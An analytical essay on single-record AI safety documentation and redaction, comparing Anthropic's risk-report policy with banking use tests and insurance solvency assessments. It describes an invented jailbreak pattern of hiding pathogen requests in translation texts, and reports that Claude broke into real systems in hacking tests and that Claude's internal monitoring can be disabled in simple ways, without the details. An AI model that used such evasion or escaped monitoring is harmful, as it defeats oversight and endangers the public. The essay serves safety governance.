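Boeing's engineers changed how far MCAS could move the stabilizer, but nobody put the new figure in the documents that went to the FAA. A company can make this mistake less likely by writing each fact down only once. Its engineers keep a single record of their safety claims, with the argument and evidence for each. When the regulator or the public needs a document, an editor copies the relevant entries and removes whatever that reader shouldn't have. Anyone with access to the record can then check that version against it line by line.

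The record has to start long before the release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for AI mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because the developer's tests found no problem. They say an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because the test planes didn't crash. An AI company that took this advice might record, months before it had a model to test, why it removed certain virology papers from the training data. The wish to launch on time is also less likely to influence an entry written that early.

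Feakins and colleagues also found a published AI safety argument that backed the claim "no risk of novel cyberattack" with evidence but gave no reason why the evidence supported it. A record with a separate place for the argument makes such a gap easier to see.

### An invented example

Suppose a company has a filter meant to stop its model from helping people with dangerous pathogens. The company closes an account after five blocked attempts, and its safety framework allows the filter to miss at most 5% of attacks. Testers try 200 attacks, and 4 get through. The measured miss rate is 2%, but with so few misses the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 5% (a 95% interval). The release date is 10 March.

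| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Engineering entry | Claim: an attacker will lose the account before getting help. Argument: few attacks pass the filter, and the account closes after five blocked attempts. Evidence: on 3 March, filter version 7 missed 4 of 200 attacks (2%; 95% interval 0.5% to 5%). Doubts: 3 of the 4 misses were among the 20 attacks that hid the request in a text for translation. I suspect the filter skips the end of long texts. We tested for only two days. Fix due 20 March. |
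| Regulator's version | On 3 March, filter version 7 missed 4 of 200 attacks (2%; 95% interval 0.5% to 5%). Our framework's limit is 5%. Accounts close after five blocked attempts. An improved filter is due on 20 March. |
| Public version | In testing, our filter blocked 98% of attempts to get help with dangerous pathogens. We close accounts that keep trying. |

Both shorter versions are true, but neither mentions the translation trick. Of the 20 attacks that used it, 3 succeeded (15%), compared with only 1 of the other 180. An attacker needs just one of the first five attempts to get past the filter, so the trick makes a large difference.

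| Chance that one attempt gets through | Chance of success before the account closes |
|---|---|
| 2%, the average in the test | 10% |
| 5%, the top of the interval | 23% |
| 15%, the rate with the translation trick | 56% |

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Twenty attacks are also too few to estimate the 15% rate precisely, and the true rate could be as low as 3% or as high as 38%. Still, the engineer's claim that an attacker will lose the account first looks doubtful if the attacker knows the trick.

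| What is missing | Missing from | Would it change a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the four misses used one trick | Regulator's and public versions | Yes. The regulator might ask the company to delay the release until the fix is ready. |
| The testers had only two days | Regulator's and public versions | Possibly. The regulator might ask for a longer test. |
| The engineer's guess at the cause | Regulator's and public versions | Probably not for the regulator, but an engineer at another company could check her own filter for the same fault. |
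| The number of attacks and the interval | Public version | Yes, for a researcher deciding whether to rely on the 98%. One miss in 50 attacks would give the same figure, with an interval reaching about 11%. |
| The date of the fix | Public version | Possibly. A cautious customer might wait ten days. |
| The 200 transcripts | All three | Yes, if the graders made mistakes. With one more miss, the interval would extend to nearly 6%, above the framework's limit. |

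The company can fix most of this with little work. It can give the regulator the whole entry, except perhaps the engineer's guess, and the entry can link to the transcripts. In the public version, the company could give the counts and add that most of the misses shared one weakness, which it is fixing. Attackers would then know that a weakness exists, but not what it is.

An editor who has just read the full entry will find it hard to judge whether a deletion matters. The company could show the full entry to ten engineers and the shortened one to another ten, and ask both groups whether they would release the model on 10 March. If the answers differ, the editor has cut too much.

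### Who sees which version at Anthropic

Anthropic does something similar with its risk reports, though its staff write each one from scratch every few months instead of copying it from a running record. The company then removes passages from the full report for some readers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary policy, in force since July 2026, sets out what each reader receives.

| Reader | Version |
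|---|---|
| The public | Redacted, with each redaction disclosed |
| Staff with ordinary clearance | Minimally redacted |
| At least 200 employees | Complete |
| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The report, along with internal feedback on it |
| Outside reviewers, when Anthropic uses them | Complete, except where the law forbids sharing or Anthropic would lose a legal right by it |

The policy has no version for regulators because Anthropic addresses legal requirements in separate documents. It lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as reasons for redacting and allows for others, whereas California permits only the reasons on its list.

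Anthropic has to disclose that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason, which it warns will often be very general. In the contents list of its February report, Anthropic marked one missing part only as "[Appendix redacted]", so a reader can't tell whether it matters. In the report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic explained all its redactions together, saying the text would either make misuse easier or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. An engineer would want to know which reason applies to each gap, because information that makes misuse easier is more likely than a trade secret to bear on how dangerous the model is.

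Until July, everyone with ordinary clearance was entitled to the complete report. Anthropic said it made the change because the company had grown and because some information important to the risk assessment was too sensitive to share so widely. Restricting access is a sensible precaution against leaks, but the policy also relies on employees who have read the full text to object if the public version misleads. Two hundred people is still a large group for that purpose, though the minimum doesn't rise as the company grows. It also matters whether the 200 include people who had no part in the report.

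Anthropic must arrange an outside review of a report, or part of one, whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, though that review may stay private. Without a request, a review is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic has not declared that any model has crossed that threshold, so this rule has not yet required a review. Nor would it require one for a report on a model that could replace world-leading weapons specialists, however much Anthropic redacted, unless the model could also automate AI research.

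The July revision made the first condition harder to meet, perhaps unintentionally. Anthropic specified that the research threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up progress but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace steady. Anthropic made this change because it wants the threshold to detect runaway acceleration, which has nothing to do with redaction. But the same threshold determines when outsiders must see the full report without a request from the Trust, so that duty now begins later too.

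Anthropic has done more than the policy requires by inviting METR to review several reports. Under the policy, reviewers must comment on the redactions, including whether any are relevant to a disagreement they have with the report. They can't publish confidential material but are otherwise free to criticize. METR saw both versions of the pilot sabotage report and found the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025).

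The policy also lets Anthropic give different chapters to different reviewers, as long as each chapter goes to at least one reviewer. This suits a report that covers both virology and machine learning. However, one of Claude's criticisms of the August report depended on comparing a claim in one chapter with a failure described in another, and a reviewer who had only one chapter would have missed the problem.

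### Making banks use the figures they report

Even if a regulator's version matches the record exactly, the regulator may learn little from it about how the company is run, because managers may rely on other figures. Bank supervisors have a rule against this, called the use test.

Banks must hold capital to absorb losses, and some are allowed to calculate the amount from their own estimates of risk. For each loan, these banks estimate the probability that the borrower will default within a year, how much the borrower would owe at that point, and the share of that amount the bank would lose. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss. A €1 million loan with a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss has an expected loss of €8,000 a year. If the bank reports a 1% chance instead, the expected loss falls to €4,000 and the bank needs less capital.

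The Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026), guidance from the body that sets international banking standards, warns that a bank which uses its estimates only for this calculation may try to minimize its capital instead of measuring risk accurately. It therefore requires the estimates to play "an essential role" in how the bank runs its business. If the bank sets its interest rates with the same false estimate of 1%, it undercharges the borrower by €4,000 a year for the risk.

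The bank must prove that it uses the estimates, and supervisors look for them in planning, loan management (approval, pricing, lending limits and even staff pay) and internal reports. The figures can differ between uses, since regulators may require a bank to assume a recession when it would normally price loans for average conditions, but the bank must be able to explain the difference. In its version of the rule, *Use and experience tests* (2024), the British bank regulator (the PRA) also expects firms to justify any deviation.

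The Basel Committee also lists signs that a bank is complying only on paper. The bank's staff might calculate the estimates from worse data than they use for their own decisions, or the bank might have no process for detecting when the estimates become less accurate. Supervisors expect evidence that people inside the bank have challenged the estimates. A loan officer who loses business because an estimate is too high has a reason to complain, and her complaint is evidence that somebody relies on the estimate.

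The use test takes figures prepared for a supervisor, an outside reader who can impose costs, and adds a second group of readers, the bank's own managers, who lose money if the figures are wrong. The American tax reform of 1986 also gave firms' profit figures a second purpose, which made them less informative, but the reader it added was an outsider who could impose costs.

Insurers in the EU have a related duty, the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment, which has applied since 2016 under the Solvency II directive. Each insurer must assess how much capital its own risks and plans require, whether it will keep meeting the legal requirements, and how far its risks differ from the assumptions behind the official capital formula. It must take the results into account in its strategic decisions and report them to its supervisor within two weeks of finishing. The reporting arrangement is close to the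 single-record design. Under EU guidelines, an insurer should keep a record of each assessment and produce an internal report and a supervisory report, but it may send its supervisor the internal report if that is detailed enough.

The directive also states that the assessment is not used to calculate a capital requirement, so an insurer can report an unusual risk without automatically having to hold more capital, though supervisors may still order extra capital in exceptional cases. Similarly, Anthropic can now report a high risk without automatically having to pause.

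### Compliance in substance or in form

The evidence from banks is discouraging. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), Behn, Haselmann and Vig used German banks' gradual move to their own risk models to study the loans they made. The default rates that banks estimated for their supervisors were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. Yet the banks charged higher interest on loans made under the new system, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier. The use test should prevent this kind of gap between reported and working figures. Interest rates also reflect competition and costs, so they don't prove on their own that the banks kept a second set of estimates.

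*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared the risk estimates that different American banks reported for the same borrower when they had lent to it jointly. Banks that were short of capital tended to report lower risk. Their estimates also explained less of the variation in their loan prices than better-capitalized banks' estimates did, another sign that the banks short of capital weren't relying on the figures they reported.

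Using a figure internally doesn't guarantee that it's accurate either. In January 2012, an investment office at JPMorgan Chase exceeded a risk limit. The bank then adopted a new model that cut the office's measured risk by about half, and the traders went on to lose more than $6 billion. A US Senate investigation later found errors in the model. The traders relied on the figure every day, but they wanted it to be low, as a bank short of capital does.

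Insurers seem to have done somewhat better, though the evidence for this is supervisors' impressions. In 2017 the EU's insurance authority reviewed the first assessments and reported good progress, but wanted boards to be more involved and insurers to examine their risks more thoroughly. For banks, the Basel Committee agreed that year to supplement the use test with a floor. A bank that uses its own models can't reduce the total used to set its capital requirement below 72.5% of what the standard method gives.

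Under a use test for AI, the regulator would ask which decisions depended on a figure in its version. In the invented example, the company should be able to show how it chose to close an account after five blocked attempts. If the regulator's version gives a miss rate of 2% but the company hired enough reviewers for a rate of 15%, the regulator should ask why. The test would work best where a wrong figure hurts the company, for example by leaving it with too few reviewers. It would do little for the figure used to decide whether a model can launch, because the managers who use it may want it to be low, as JPMorgan's traders did.

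### What a single record can't prevent

Outsiders can demand an internal record. After Claude broke into real systems during hacking tests, members of Congress asked Anthropic for information. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about the prompts it gave the models, what their reasoning traces showed, and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. The letter is not a court order, but a plaintiff could seek the same material. AI developers lack the legal protection that American hospitals have for their analysis of errors.

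The single-record design may even make a lawsuit easier for a plaintiff to win. A plaintiff with all three versions could compare them and see that the company had removed the sentence about translation. The company's best defense is a reason the editor wrote down at the time, such as "would show attackers how to get through". An editor probably shouldn't remove a sentence unless she has a reason she would be willing to read out in court.

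A legitimate redaction can still remove the fact a reader most needs. In its August risk report, Anthropic admitted that there are some simple ways to disable its system for monitoring Claude inside the company. According to ai.rud.is (2026), the details appear only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. It considers this reasonable but still a notable gap. The redaction is partly meant to keep future AI models from using the public text to learn how to escape monitoring. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's current models don't mention these weaknesses when asked to guess the most important ones.

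Keeping the details of the monitoring secret makes sense, but outside engineers then can't judge how far to trust it, and much of the report's argument about misalignment depends on it. The details are also hard to keep secret inside a company where AI models do much of the work. Claude, for example, reviewed the draft against internal records. A company that keeps all its safety knowledge in one record would have to restrict models' access to it as carefully as people's.

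The hardest problem is that engineers may write differently once they know who else will read the record. The engineer in the example might leave out "We tested for only two days" if she expects an editor to send it to the regulator. Comparing the versions would not reveal the omission, because the sentence was never in the record. At GM, some employees stopped taking notes at safety meetings, though nobody had told them to stop.

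If the testing program itself records the number of attacks, the misses and the hours spent, the engineer can't soften those facts, but she can still leave out her doubts. The company could track the share of entries that include a doubt before and after the regulator starts receiving versions. If that share falls from 60% to 20% while tests fail as often as before, the engineers have probably become more guarded. They may also move their doubts to chat messages. A review like Claude's could find them there, although engineers who know that a reviewer reads the chat may become guarded there too.

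### Audits and machine-readable records

If the record is wrong, every version repeats the error, so somebody has to compare the record with the system as well as the versions with the record. During the eleven months when Anthropic's biological filters didn't run on contractors' conversations, the staff who wrote the company's reports didn't know about the gap. A single record would have contained the same mistake, and an auditor who compared the versions with it would have found them consistent.

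Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. It is therefore easier for auditors today to confirm that a public version is faithful to the safety record than to confirm that the record is true. Brundage and colleagues also propose giving the full audit report to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. The public version of an auditor's report can then leave out decisive facts, just as the company's own can.

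After the hacking incidents, METR agreed to carry out an investigation with more direct access to the evidence. Anthropic promised METR access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and allowed its employees to share confidential information. The initial agreement was for eight weeks. METR can use the transcripts to check what the models did instead of relying on Anthropic's description, and employees may mention doubts that nobody wrote down.

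Machine-readable records would also help keep the versions up to date. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, proposes a system card that doubles as a running record of a system's hazards and fixes. Each safety hazard would get its own identifier, like the numbers that software companies already use for security flaws. The paper criticizes today's cards for consisting mostly of text written by people, and its writers want more of it in a form that software can process. They have not tested whether their design makes systems safer.

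In the invented example, the record would store the miss rate once, and all three versions would copy it from the record. If a new test in April found a rate of 6%, software could update the figure everywhere and alert the regulator that the filter no longer met the 5% limit. It could also flag any other claim that relied on the old result. When Anthropic raised its alignment risk rating in August, such software would have immediately flagged its July argument for Claude Opus 5 for review.

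Identifiers would make it harder to lose track of a hazard between versions. If software had counted the Nimrod's open hazards and printed the total on the cover of every version, BAE could not have left the total out of its presentation. Illinois's requirement for machine-readable risk summaries could eventually let outsiders make similar counts across companies, if the companies use the same fields.

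However, fields suit some information better than others. A date, a miss rate or the status "open" fits easily into one, but the engineer's suspicion about long texts takes a sentence to explain, and the argument connecting the filter to the claim takes several. If a company filled in only the fields, the regulator would get reliable, current figures, but the engineers would get little more than a risk register.
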